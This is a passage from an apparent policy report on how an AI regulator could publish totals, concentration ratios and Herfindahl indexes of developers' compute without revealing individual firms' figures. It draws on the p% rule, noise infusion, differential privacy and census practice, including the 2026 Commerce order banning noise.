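Requests from the public can create the same problem. The Government Analysis Function describes someone asking, perhaps under freedom-of-information law, for an industry's turnover excluding one business. If the office has already published the industry's total turnover, answering the request reveals that business's turnover. Percentages and averages aren't automatically safer, because a reader may be able to combine them with another table to recover an unsafe total.

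### Companies that share information or an owner

The p% rule assumes that each company knows only its own figure. If several companies pool their figures, the office can subtract all of them in the test. For a coalition of n − 1 companies against the largest, a total is unsafe if

X − x1 − x2 − … − xn < (p/100) × x1

In the five-company example, the second and third companies have 42 between them, so together they can estimate the largest company's figure at 58, which is 16% too high. If the fourth joins them, the estimate falls to 53, which is only 6% too high, so the total fails at p = 10. A minimum count can also allow for coalitions. A total needs at least five companies to stop three of them from working out another's exact figure.

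British offices accept the risk that separate businesses will pool their figures, because they consider it low. This approach may be too lax for AI, where a cloud company or an economist with access to a case file could know several developers' figures without the developers pooling them.

Public figures let any reader do what a coalition can do by pooling its members' figures. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a total for 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and must publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those figures from the total to find the last company's. The chapter advises against withholding every total with fewer than 101 companies for this reason, since an office usually can't tell how many figures a reader might have. A regulator with five developers can check what each has published. It could subtract the public figures from the total and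 apply the p% rule to what remains.

Common ownership can make an unsafe total look safe. Suppose four companies have figures of 35, 30, 30 and 5. If they are treated separately, the total passes the p% rule at p = 10, because the two smallest companies have 35 between them and the rule requires only 3.5. But if the largest company and one of the companies with 30 belong to the same group, the figures become 65, 30 and 5. The smallest figure, 5, is less than the required 6.5, so the total is unsafe.

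*Magnitude tabular data* recommends combining the figures of companies with the same owner before applying the rules. British offices count whole corporate groups for the minimum count, but they apply the p% rule to the individual units that fill in the survey. The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that a total can be safe for the units but unsafe for the groups. Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator could apply both rules to groups with little extra work.

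### Keeping the parameters secret

Many offices explain their rule but don't reveal the value of p. Sullivan writes that the Census Bureau tells nobody outside the Bureau what the value is, and the British and Dutch guidance also requires it to be kept secret.

Publishing a total reveals that it passed the test, and a company that knows p can use this to narrow its estimate of a competitor's figure. Suppose three companies have 60, 34 and 6, and the office uses p = 10. The total only just passes, because the smallest company's figure is exactly 10% of the largest company's figure, x1. The second company subtracts its own 34 from 100 and learns that x1 can't be more than 66. If it knows p, it also knows that the smallest company has at least a tenth of x1, so 1.1 × x1 can't be more than 66 and x1 can't be more than 60. That ceiling is the true figure, although the second company can't tell,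 because it doesn't know that the total only just passed.

Revealing a range for p weakens the protection. A reader who knows only that p is at least 5 can lower the ceiling from 66 to about 63. Some US agencies nevertheless published their thresholds as of 2004, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*. Keeping p secret also makes it harder for developers to judge how well a published total protects them. A regulator could instead choose a higher p and publish it, which would withhold more totals but let everyone check the rule.

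### Asking the largest companies for permission

A company can grant a waiver, which allows a statistical agency to publish a total that might reveal the company's figure. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, used waivers for its regular estimates of crops and livestock when it considered them in the industry's interest. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reports that everyone whose figure might be revealed had to agree, that they could withdraw their consent, and that NASS renewed the agreements every five years. NASS didn't allow waivers for its Census of Agriculture.

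NASS's *Confidentiality Pledge* promises that NASS will not publish data that would identify a farm's figures unless it has written permission. If only one farm in a county grows a crop, NASS combines that farm's figures with those of farms in other counties. In a 2026 filing, NASS proposed adding "without your consent" to the confidentiality statement in its surveys.

An office can include waivers in the p% rule. Let xs be the largest figure from a company that hasn't given a waiver, and xr the largest figure from any other company. The total is unsafe if

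X − xs − xr < (p/100) × xs

The total for the companies with 60, 35 and 5 failed at p = 10. If the largest company agrees to publication, the office only has to protect the other two. The largest can subtract its own 60 from the total and estimate the second company's figure at 40, which is 14% too high, so the total passes. At p = 15 it would still fail, and the office would also need the second company's permission. If there were only two companies, both would have to agree.

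An AI regulator may therefore need permission from only one or two developers to publish a total covering every developer. A developer might agree if it has already disclosed most of the information, as OpenAI has with its power capacity. But the developer with the most to hide can refuse, and a developer that later withdraws consent can interrupt a series that readers rely on.

In foreign trade statistics, an office protects a company only if it asks, instead of by default. The office then withholds a total if that company is the largest contributor to it and accounts for more than a set share. *Magnitude tabular data* explains that the usual rules would have required withholding a very large part of the trade tables, and that publishing them drew no serious complaints for a long time.

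The US Energy Information Administration planned to publish some energy supply statistics without disclosure protection, where a few large companies dominated and the usual rules would have removed much of the useful detail. It announced the plan, invited public comments, and then warned companies in the survey materials that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate their figures. The AI industry has a similar structure, but advance notice alone wouldn't release Cal OES from its duties under SB 53, or the AI Office from its duties under Article 78.

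## What concentration ratios and the Herfindahl index reveal

With so few developers, an HHI or a concentration ratio can reveal more about one company than the industry's total number of chips would. A regulator wary of publishing that total might still prefer to publish a concentration measure, because it contains no chip counts and names no company.

### Working out two rivals' shares from an HHI

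Suppose three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of the chips. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, uses the same shares as an example. Their HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The largest company knows its own share and knows that it has two rivals. If it calls their shares a and b, it can write

a + b = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

a² + b² = 0.38 − 0.25 = 0.13

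Squaring the first equation gives a² + 2ab + b² = 0.25. Subtracting the second leaves 2ab = 0.12, so ab = 0.06. Two numbers that add up to 0.5 and multiply to 0.06 are the solutions of

t² − 0.5t + 0.06 = 0

t = (0.5 ± √(0.25 − 0.24)) / 2 = 0.3 or 0.2

The largest company now has both rivals' exact shares. The algebra doesn't show which rival has 30%, but a company usually knows which of its two competitors is bigger. The other two can do the same calculation. In general, a company with share s in a group of three, with an HHI of H, finds its rivals' shares from

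(1 − s ± √(2(H − s²) − (1 − s)²)) / 2

A total for these three companies would pass the p% rule, because the second company could conclude only that the largest had at most 70%, which is 40% too high. Publishing the HHI as well would let the second company calculate the largest company's share exactly.

Larger groups have a similar weakness. To recover one company's figure from a total, a reader needs the figures of all the others. If the HHI is also published, the reader can work out two missing figures. Three of five developers could pool their shares to find the other two, and a reader who found three shares in public sources could do the same. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, already adds up the squared shares of companies named in public sources to get a minimum HHI. Subtracting such a minimum from an official HHI leaves the sum of the squared shares of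 the companies whose figures are still secret.

Rounding the HHI helps conceal individual companies' shares if it is coarse enough. An HHI published as 0.38 could be anything from 0.375 to 0.385, so the largest of the three companies could work out only that the second company's share is between 25% and 32%. If the HHI were rounded to four significant digits, the largest company could work out that share to within 0.03 percentage points.

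The same rounding hides less when one company is dominant. In Kvålseth's examples, five percentage points of share move from the smallest of four companies to the largest. The HHI rises from 0.26 to 0.28 if the largest starts with 30%, and from 0.53 to 0.60 if it starts with 70%.

### What an outsider can work out

An outsider has no share of its own to subtract but can still use the Herfindahl index, H, to bound the largest share, s1. No share is bigger than s1, so each company's squared share is at most s1 times its share. The shares add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most s1, which means s1 is at least H. H also includes s1² as a term, so s1 is at most √H. If H is 0.38, the largest share is between 38% and 61.6%.

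Knowing the number of companies, n, lowers the ceiling. If the largest company has a share of x, the other companies have 1 − x between them. Their squares add up to the least when their shares are equal, in which case the sum is (1 − x)²/(n − 1). So

H ≥ x² + (1 − x)²/(n − 1)

and solving for x gives

x ≤ (1 + √((n − 1)(nH − 1))) / n

For three companies and an HHI of 0.38, the ceiling is (1 + √0.28)/3, or 51.0%.

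The outsider can also raise the floor above H by looking for the smallest leader that could produce this HHI. That happens when as many companies as possible tie for first place and one more takes whatever is left. For an HHI of 0.38, two companies tie at x and a third has 1 − 2x:

2x² + (1 − 2x)² = 0.38

This gives x = 42.2%, so the outsider can place the largest company's share between 42.2% and 51.0%. By similar reasoning, the second largest has between 24.5% and 42.2%, and the third between 15.7% and 24.5%.

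The table shows how the range for the largest share varies with the number of companies. The right-hand column uses the HHI of the six developers in the earlier example, who have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the chips.

| Number of companies | HHI of 0.38 | HHI of 0.2602 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.2% to 51.0% | Impossible |
| 4 | 42.2% to 56.2% | 27.9% to 33.7% |
| 5 | 42.2% to 57.9% | 27.9% to 41.9% |
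| 6 | 42.2% to 58.8% | 27.9% to 44.6% |
| 10 | 42.2% to 60.2% | 27.9% to 48.0% |
| Unknown | 42.2% to 61.6% | 27.9% to 51.0% |

The ceiling on the leader's share rises with each extra company because the leader's rivals can be smaller, and small shares add almost nothing to the HHI. The floor stays the same because the arrangement that produces it doesn't need the extra companies. For an HHI of 0.38, the fourth and fifth companies account for most of the increase in the range between them. Keeping the number of developers secret would therefore protect the leader only slightly, even if outsiders had no other way to count them.

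The ranges are narrowest at the two ends of the scale. If five companies have an HHI of exactly 0.2, the minimum for five, each must have 20%. If the HHI is 0.8, the largest company has between 88.7% and 89.4%, however many rivals it has.

### Concentration ratios

CR1 is the largest company's share, so publishing it discloses one company's figure. An outsider might not know whose share it is, since Epoch AI's estimates can't establish whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had the most compute. The companies themselves would have a much better idea.

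Each of the top two companies can subtract its own share from CR2 to get the other's. If there are only three companies, anyone can also subtract CR2 from 100% to get the smallest company's share.

CR3 protects the top three better, because each of them learns only the combined share of the other two. In the six-developer example, CR3 is 80%. Developer B has 25% and can calculate that A and C have 55% between them. If B knows it is second, it knows C has no more than 25%. C must also have at least 6.7%, the average share of the three smaller companies, which split the remaining 20%. A therefore has between 30% and 48.3%.

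The developers outside the top three need protection too. With five developers, CR3 leaves only two outside, and each can work out the other's share. CR3 therefore needs at least six developers and CR4 at least seven, so that three remain outside.

Concentration ratios are safer than an HHI partly because they contain less information, but for the same reason the two measures can rank industries differently. Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, found that flights between London and New York had a higher CR4 than smartphones (60% against 57%) but a lower HHI (between 0.11 and 0.13, against between 0.13 and 0.15). A regulator that published only CR4 could mislead readers about which industry was more concentrated.

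### Publishing several measures together

If a regulator publishes CR3, CR4 and the HHI together to give a fuller picture, it reveals the fourth-largest company's exact share, which is CR4 minus CR3. For the six developers, this is 90% − 80% = 10%, D's share. Only E and F are outside the top four, so each can also work out the other's share by subtracting its own from the remaining 10%.

B can now estimate A's share closely. It knows that A and C have 55% between them, D has 10%, and E and F share the last 10%. The squared shares of E and F must add up to between 0.005, if they have 5% each, and 0.01, if one of them has the full 10%. B subtracts its own squared share, D's squared share and each of these limits in turn from the HHI of 0.2602. This leaves between 0.1777 and 0.1827 for the sum of A's and C's squared shares. Solving the same kind of quadratic as before puts A between 39.0% and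 40.0%.

The table shows how the range for A's share narrows with each set of measures. It assumes that everyone knows there are six developers and that B knows its rank.

| Measures published | B's range for A | An outsider's range for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% to 75% | 16.7% to 100% |
| CR3 | 30% to 48.3% | 26.7% to 66.7% |
| CR3 and CR4 | 30% to 45% | 26.7% to 60% |
| HHI | 32.1% to 41.1% | 27.9% to 44.6% |
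| CR3, CR4 and HHI | 39.0% to 40.0% | 33.4% to 41.2% |

B's final range is narrow because the only fact B lacks is how E and F split their 10%, which hardly affects the HHI. Even if B didn't know how many small developers there were, its range would widen only to 39–41%. Checking each measure separately would miss this problem.

### Shares and amounts

A share usually reveals less than an amount. A rival that learns a developer has 30% of the industry's chips doesn't know whether that means 300,000 chips or 3 million, so it can't judge how large a model the developer could train.

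Leaving out the total also makes the calculations above harder. A company needs its own share to do them, but in practice it knows its chip count and needs the industry total to convert that count into a share.

Suppose the three companies with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 chips, and the regulator publishes only the HHI. An outsider can work out that the largest company's share is between 42.2% and 51.0%. The largest company can combine that range with its own chip count to estimate that the industry has between 981,000 and 1,186,000 chips. It can then narrow the second company's count only to between about 240,000 and 500,000, rather than calculate it exactly.

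If the regulator also publishes the total of one million chips, this protection disappears. The largest company can divide its 500,000 chips by the total to get its share of 50%, solve the quadratic for its rivals' shares, and multiply those by the total to get exactly 300,000 and 200,000 chips. Outsiders can also convert their range for the largest company's share into a range of about 422,000 to 510,000 chips.

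If the regulator published CR1, the largest company could work out the total without an official figure, by dividing its own 500,000 chips by 50% to get one million. An outside estimate of the total would reveal much less. If the largest company knew the total only to within 10%, it could place the second company between about 240,000 and 422,000 chips. A regulator that publishes an HHI should therefore avoid publishing an exact total for the same companies and date, and check that nobody else has published one.

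### How British output checkers treat these measures

Secure research facilities let researchers analyse confidential records, then check their results before release. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) recommends the usual minimum of three companies for each statistic, but many facilities require more because readers may compare overlapping results.

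For concentration ratios and HHIs, Griffiths and colleagues add a dominance limit on the largest company's share, often 40%. In their example, the top three of 13 oil-refining companies have 70% of turnover, and they warn that one company probably dominates. The ratio alone doesn't show this, since the largest company's share could be anywhere from 23% to 64%, but the checker can look at the underlying records.

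Their suggested remedies are harder to use for AI:

- A facility can replace the top three with the top ten, but the top ten of five to ten developers have 100%.
- It can rank industries by competitiveness without giving figures, but an AI regulator has only one industry to rank.
- It can publish a range, round the figure or add noise, which are all still possible with few companies.
- As a last resort, it can let the researcher describe the extent of competition in words.

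A range also has to suit the number of companies. *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the US merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 (0.18) as highly concentrated. But five companies always have an HHI of at least 2,000, so reporting that five developers were "highly concentrated" would reveal nothing about their market shares.

British facilities also have a newer system that sorts statistics into classes with similar risks. *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, explains that "safe" statistics have no meaningful risk, while "unsafe" ones need checking before release. Concentration ratios are in the same class as totals and averages, which is unsafe. The HHI counts as safe if it covers at least three companies and is below a limit such as 0.81.

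The limit of 0.81 corresponds to a largest share of about 90%. Above that, the square root of the HHI is almost the same as the leader's share. Below it, the argument for safety is that different sets of shares can produce the same HHI. For example, shares of 45%, 45% and 10% and shares of 58%, 22% and 20% both give 0.42, but only after rounding from 0.415 and 0.4248. A company that knows its own share can also rule out most of the alternatives.

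Supporters of the safe classification also see no meaningful risk in comparing two HHIs, because adding a company changes every share. But if the other companies' figures stay the same, their shares all shrink by the same proportion. When a newcomer has a share of g, the new HHI is

(1 − g)² × old HHI + g²

Suppose a regulator publishes an HHI of 0.2602 for six developers, then adds a seventh that filed late. The seventh has 90,000 chips, and the other six have one million between them. The revised HHI is 0.2258. Anyone can calculate from the two HHI figures that the newcomer has either 8.3% or 33% of the new total, and a reader who knows that the newcomer is small can rule out 33%.

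### How the US research data centres treat them

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Center Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) also sets a basic minimum of three companies. Researchers must show that the amounts behind a ratio or other derived measure pass the p% rule, or an older dominance rule for data from before 1992. A researcher who wants to publish an HHI of chips would therefore have to test the underlying chip counts.

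The Bureau also requires researchers to check the difference between two overlapping groups when they publish the same statistic for both. CR4 covers one more company than CR3, so publishing both would fail the minimum count. For a list of the top few industries, researchers must check each listed industry and all the others combined. The same approach would stop a regulator from publishing CR3 for five developers, since only two would remain.

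The Bureau also withholds ratios and coefficients of variation calculated from fewer than 15 observations. A coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. Its square equals n × HHI − 1, where n is the number of companies, so anyone who knows n can convert the coefficient into an HHI. The Bureau therefore has good reason to withhold both if it withholds either.

### Whether these thresholds suit five to ten developers

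The British limit of 0.81 is too lenient. An HHI of 0.8 would pass, although it reveals the leader's share to within one percentage point. Even at 0.6, an outsider can work out that the leader's share is between 72.4% and 77.5%.

British checkers can also compare the largest share with the square root of the HHI, and refuse to release the HHI if the two are too close. For the companies with 50%, 30% and 20%, the square root is 61.6%, which seems far enough from 50% to be safe. But a reader who knows there are three companies would use the lower ceiling of 51.0%, only 2% above the true share.

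A 40% limit on the largest share blocks many of the riskiest cases, but it also stops the regulator from publishing when one developer clearly dominates, which is when the public would most want to know. The limit doesn't guarantee safety either, because developer A is right at the limit with 40%, and B could estimate A's share almost as closely if it were 39%.

The American rules are stricter about small groups but don't fully solve the problem. The p% rule passes the three companies with 50%, 30% and 20%, even though each can work out the others' exact shares from the HHI. The minimum of 15 would prevent this, but it would also rule out every HHI for five to ten developers, even those that would reveal very little.

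These thresholds are shortcuts for facilities that check many different results, often from datasets with hundreds or thousands of companies. An AI regulator could instead calculate what each developer could learn about each of the others. With ten developers there are only 90 cases, and the regulator could include every other measure it had published and any shares already public in each calculation.

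## How census bureaus release data on firms and people

For decades the US Census Bureau has published concentration ratios and Herfindahl-Hirschman indexes (HHIs) for manufacturing industries, including some with only a dozen companies. Its 2022 figures also include HHIs for other sectors. The Bureau has tried most of the known ways to disguise confidential returns on companies and people.

### Why companies are harder to protect than people

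A 43-year-old woman in a large city is hard to identify in a census table because thousands of others resemble her. If a table exposes someone with an unusual combination of age and ancestry, the Bureau can merge categories until that person is grouped with others. Readers lose little, because few of them were looking for information about that one person.

Merging doesn't hide a giant company, because it is still the largest contributor to almost any total that includes it. People who use the statistics also want such companies included. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) points out that methods for protecting data on people try to mask outliers, but the outliers in business data are the large companies economists most need to study.

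Sampling protects people too. If a survey questions one household in 40, a neighbour who recognises a description can't be sure it fits the family next door, since that family probably wasn't in the survey. The largest companies don't get this protection, because a business survey needs them for accurate totals and everyone therefore knows they are in the data. The Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology* says the Bureau surveyed every company with more than one location and every single-location company whose payroll exceeded a cut-off for its industry, and sampled only the smaller ones.

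### Concentration figures in the Economic Census

The Economic Census collects sales, payroll and employment figures every five years from American businesses, which must answer by law. Title 13 of the United States Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would disclose the operations of an individual business. According to the Bureau's *Economic Census Data Dictionary*, it replaces any such figure with a "D", though it sometimes gives a range instead, such as sales of "$1 billion to less than $5 billion". In 2022 it also dropped every row with fewer than three companies or three locations.

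For each industry, the Census Bureau publishes the shares of the 4, 8, 20 and 50 largest companies, and an HHI for the largest 50. In *Concentration Ratios* (2006), which covers 2002, it treats the three branches of the sugar industry very differently.

| Industry | Companies | Shipments ($ million) | CR4 (%) | CR8 (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarcane mills | 30 | 1,664 | 51.4 | 69.8 | 887.6 |
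| Cane sugar refining | 13 | 2,697 | D | 99.9 | D |
| Beet sugar | 12 | 2,269 | 79.5 | 97.4 | 2,082.0 |
| All sugar manufacturing | 52 | 6,630 | 58.5 | 75.3 | 1,062.2 |

Beet sugar is the encouraging precedent for publishing AI statistics. The industry had only 12 companies and was nearly as concentrated as the six invented developers in the earlier example, but the Bureau published its CR4, CR8, HHI and total shipments. An outsider can use these figures and the same algebra as before to place the largest company's share between about 29% and 38%, or $660 million to $850 million of shipments. A guess in the middle of that range would be within 15% of the true figure, which the Bureau evidently found acceptable.

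Cane sugar refining had one more company, but the Bureau withheld the industry's CR4 and HHI. It does not explain why it withholds individual figures. It may have withheld the CR4 because a reader could have subtracted it from the CR8 to get the combined share of the fifth- to eighth-largest refiners, and one refiner may have accounted for nearly all of that share. The Bureau also withheld the share of the 50 largest companies in sugar manufacturing as a whole, probably because there were only two other companies.

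Readers can work out a range for the withheld refining HHI from the published figures. Refiners made 40.7% of all sugar shipments, so their squared shares count towards the HHI for all sugar manufacturing, 1,062.2, with a weight of 0.407², or about 0.165. Subtracting the contributions of the mills and beet companies from 1,062.2 and dividing the remainder by 0.165 gives an upper bound of about 4,600. The true figure would be lower if any company were active in two branches. The lower bound is about 1,250, which assumes that eight refiners of equal size share 99.9% of refining shipments. A range this wide probably does no harm, but the Bureau could only know that by checking the tables against each other.

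Few industries are as concentrated as AI. *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?*, from the American Action Forum, reports that in 2022 the four largest companies had 34.7% of sales on average in the most narrowly defined industries, and 70% or more in only 8% of them. It adds that the Census Bureau publishes these ratios only for the whole country, to protect companies. Hospitals therefore look unconcentrated nationally, even though a rural area with a single hospital has no competition. The 2002 figures did not come out until May 2006, and data that old would be of little use for AI.

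### Multiplying each company's figure by a random factor

Instead of withholding figures, an office can change them slightly before adding them up. Evans, Zayatz and Slanta (1998), in *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data*, proposed a method that the Bureau went on to use in several business series. It works like this:

1. The office chooses a minimum distortion, say about 10%.
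2. It assigns each company a direction, up or down, at random.
3. For each of the company's locations, it draws a factor close to 1.1 if the direction is up, or close to 0.9 if it is down. No factor can be close to 1.
4. It multiplies each location's figure by its factor.
5. It adds up the altered figures to make every table.

The office distorts the figures for all of a company's locations in the same direction, because otherwise the distortions would cancel out and the company's total would be nearly exact. In a sample survey, where one small business might represent 20 others, the office distorts only that business's own part of the total, because the sampling already disguises it. A very large business represents only itself, so the office applies the distortion to its full contribution.

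The office alters the records only once and produces every table from them, so the tables agree with one another and nobody has to look for combinations of figures that reveal a withheld cell. County Business Patterns, the Business Dynamics Statistics and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators all adopted this method, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*.

The catch for AI is the size of the error in a concentrated industry. Suppose each company's figure moves up or down by exactly 10%, independently of the others. The variance of the total is then 0.1² times the sum of the squared figures. Dividing by the squared total turns that sum into the HHI, so the typical error, as a fraction of the total, is

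0.1 × √HHI

with the HHI written as a fraction.

| Group of companies | HHI | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal companies | 10 | 0.3% |
| Beet sugar companies in 2002 | 2,082 | 4.6% |
| Six AI developers in the earlier example | 2,602 | 5.1% |
| 51 companies, one with 99% | about 9,800 | 9.9% |

In a large group, the upward and downward distortions cancel out. When one company dominates a group, the others can't offset its distortion, so the total is wrong by almost as much as the company's own figure. This protects the company, but it also makes totals least accurate where a single company accounts for most of the total.

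The distortions can also cancel by chance. If two companies with 500 each got factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the published total would be exactly 1,000, and each could subtract its own figure to get the other's. Neither would know that the distortions had cancelled unless the office said so. The Bureau flags some of its figures as having low, medium or high noise. These flags help honest users, but a "low" flag on a total for two companies would give each of them reason to trust its subtraction.

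If each company got a new factor every year, readers could average the results over many years and recover something close to its true size. In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, each employer keeps a permanent factor, which prevents this. But a permanent factor doesn't disguise growth. A company with a factor of 1.08 that grew from 100 to 150 would appear to grow from 108 to 162, which is also exactly 50%. An AI developer might find a rival's growth rate more valuable to know than its size.

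### Differential privacy

Multiplicative noise makes a close estimate harder, but it comes with no proof of what a clever reader could still learn. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, starts from such a guarantee and works out the noise needed to meet it. Take any two datasets that differ in one respondent's data. For every set of results that the office might publish, the method must satisfy

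P(result from dataset 1) ≤ e^ε × P(result from dataset 2)

The protection is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. With ε at 0.1, changing one respondent's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, so the published figure is hardly any evidence about that respondent. With ε at 1, the change can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee holds whatever outside information the reader has, which no rule based on counts or dominance can offer. The values of ε add up across releases, so two releases with ε at 1 are at worst like one release with ε at 2.

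The usual way to meet the guarantee is to add a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Here Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one respondent could change the true answer. The average size of the error is b. For a count of people, Δ is 1, because one person can change it by at most one. With ε at 1, the published population of a town of 40,000 would be wrong by one person on average, a negligible error.

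An HHI for a few companies has a far larger sensitivity. The table below changes only developer A's chips in the earlier example.

| A's chips (thousands) | HHI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,783 |
| 100 | 2,249 |
| 400 (the original figure) | 2,602 |
| 4,000 | 7,609 |
| 40,000 | 9,707 |

Differential privacy has to hide even changes as large as these, so the noise must be scaled to the largest possible change, whatever the actual figures are. If six companies are equal in size and one grows without limit, the HHI rises from its minimum of 1,667 towards 10,000, so Δ is about 8,333 points. With ε at 1, the average error would also be 8,333 points, as large as the index's entire range for six companies. A regulator might publish an impossible HHI, such as −3,000 or 14,000.

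Raising ε to 10 still leaves an average error of 833 points. Reducing the error to 100 points takes an ε of about 83, which lets the probability of a result change by a factor of roughly 10^36 and so gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Adding noise to the total number of chips has the same problem. The regulator would have to cap the number one company could report, and any cap high enough for the largest developer would require noise about as large as that developer's own count. The errors are large because the method is designed to hide whether a company is tiny or enormous, which is what a concentration measure for six companies is meant to show.

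### Hiding a company's size within a set percentage

A weaker promise might be enough, since rivals already know roughly how big the largest firms are. *Utility Cost of Formal Privacy for Releasing National Employer-Employee Statistics* (Haney, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2017) defines such a promise for tables on workers and their workplaces. It protects an employer's size only within a chosen percentage. If the percentage is 10, a reader can learn that a workplace has about 10,000 employees, but the published figures are only weak evidence of whether it has 10,000 or 11,000.

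They tested their methods on confidential data from the Census Bureau. Standard differential privacy added too much noise for the tables to be useful. Under the weaker definition, with ε at 1 or more, the error was comparable to that of the Bureau's existing protections, and sometimes smaller. The new methods were clearly worse for some of the more complex tables. The result is encouraging, though it comes from tables that cover many workplaces.

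The same idea greatly reduces the noise in an HHI. For six companies, a 10% change in one company's figure moves the index by at most about 256 points. The worst case is a company with about two thirds of the total and five equal rivals. With ε at 1, the average error would therefore be about 256 points instead of 8,333. Readers could usually tell the original example (HHI 2,602) from the one in which the leader has 60% (HHI 3,950), but they couldn't detect a 100-point change from one year to the next.

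The protection is much weaker for larger differences. Doubling a company's size takes a little over seven steps of 10%, so the factor of 2.7 grows to about 1,400, and a published HHI could show almost conclusively whether a rival had 300,000 chips or 600,000. Each further release weakens the guarantee again. Someone also has to choose the percentage, since neither Article 78 of the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies how close an estimate has to be before it reveals a trade secret. A developer would presumably ask for more than 10%.

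### The dispute over census records about people

The Bureau became interested in differential privacy because of its data on people and an attack on its own tables. It had protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It then published billions of counts for small areas. Each count gives an equation that the hidden records must satisfy, just as an HHI gives an equation for the hidden shares. If tables show that a block has three residents with an average age of 30, and the youngest is 10 and the oldest 60, the third must be 20. With enough tables, a computer can work out every resident's record in this way.

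The Bureau's researchers tried this on the whole country. Their first reconstruction matched the confidential records exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population. They then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases with names and addresses, and confirmed the identity of 17% of the population, or about 52 million people.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had no control group. They generated people at random and found that about half matched someone of the same age and sex in the same block. They argued that most of the Bureau's matches would be expected by chance. This was a fair criticism of the headline figure, because a guess can be correct without disclosing anything about a particular person. If nearly everyone in a block is white, for example,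 guessing "white" will usually be right.

Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, largely answered it. Using only 34 tables, they showed that an attacker could verify from published data alone that the reconstruction was perfect for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, with ages in 38 groups instead of single years. Statistical guessing works worst for people who differ from most of their neighbours. For 3.4 million such people, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than a guess. People still disagree about how much harm this would do, since race and age are less sensitive than, say, income, but the results refute the claim that aggregation had protected the people counted.

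The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. It left the state populations exact and added noise to the counts for smaller areas. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny et al., 2021) found that a trial version tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts, which could affect how states draw electoral districts. The Bureau raised ε to 17.14 for the data on people before it released the final redistricting data. This improved accuracy but considerably weakened the formal privacy guarantee, so critics could object to both the remaining noise and the weaker privacy.

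### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, forbids its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) to use noise in any statistical product. The order overruled the Census Bureau, which was still planning to use noise in the 2030 census. Both bureaus must prefer coarsening, such as rounding, merging categories or giving ranges. They may suppress a figure only where the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would largely destroy the figure's accuracy or usefulness.

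The order doesn't name techniques. The Bureau's leaders read it as banning swapping, multiplicative noise, differential privacy and most uses of synthetic data, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). The order still permits random rounding. An office that rounds to multiples of five could publish 43 as 45 with a probability of three fifths and as 40 otherwise. This method is correct on average and doesn't change the underlying record.

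The stated reason is accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns that the figures were less accurate and less trustworthy. Officials added that noise is hard to explain to users. Both points have some force, and people who dislike a number can easily attack it if a statistician has deliberately altered it. But Jarosz and colleagues report that the officials offered anecdotes instead of research, and that several people in the audience thought the agencies' experts should choose the method. They also describe leaked plans that present the order as grounds for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 questionnaire. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, note that the order moves protection back towards the standards of 1980, which the Bureau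 had called insufficient.

The first effect was a delay in August, when the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, without setting a new date. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that users of small-area data expect to lose the most, although the Bureau's leaders said that no product would end.

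The effects on business statistics are uneven. The Bureau will need to replace the multiplicative noise in County Business Patterns. Most of the main economic indicators already rely on suppression and will hardly change. The Economic Census also relies on suppression, but the order ranks suppression below coarsening, so the Bureau might have to replace some suppressed values with ranges.

BEA's experience is the most useful for an AI regulator. In *Exploring Noise Infusion for Disclosure Avoidance at BEA*, Bockrath and Yorgason (2023) studied the method of Evans and colleagues, partly because it might simplify the agency's work. BEA says it was "poised" to adopt noise when the order arrived. It turned to merging and rounding instead, and says its updated method lets it publish more data while still protecting companies. It doesn't say how the result compares with what noise would have allowed,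 but coarse figures can evidently improve on a table where many figures are withheld and marked "D".

The order does not bind Cal OES or the AI Office, but both would face the complaint behind it. A regulator that published an HHI of 2,858 when it knew the answer was 2,602 would have to explain why, and a developer unhappy with the figure could truthfully say it was wrong. An accurate range, such as "between 2,500 and 3,000", would be easier to defend.

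### Letting researchers in

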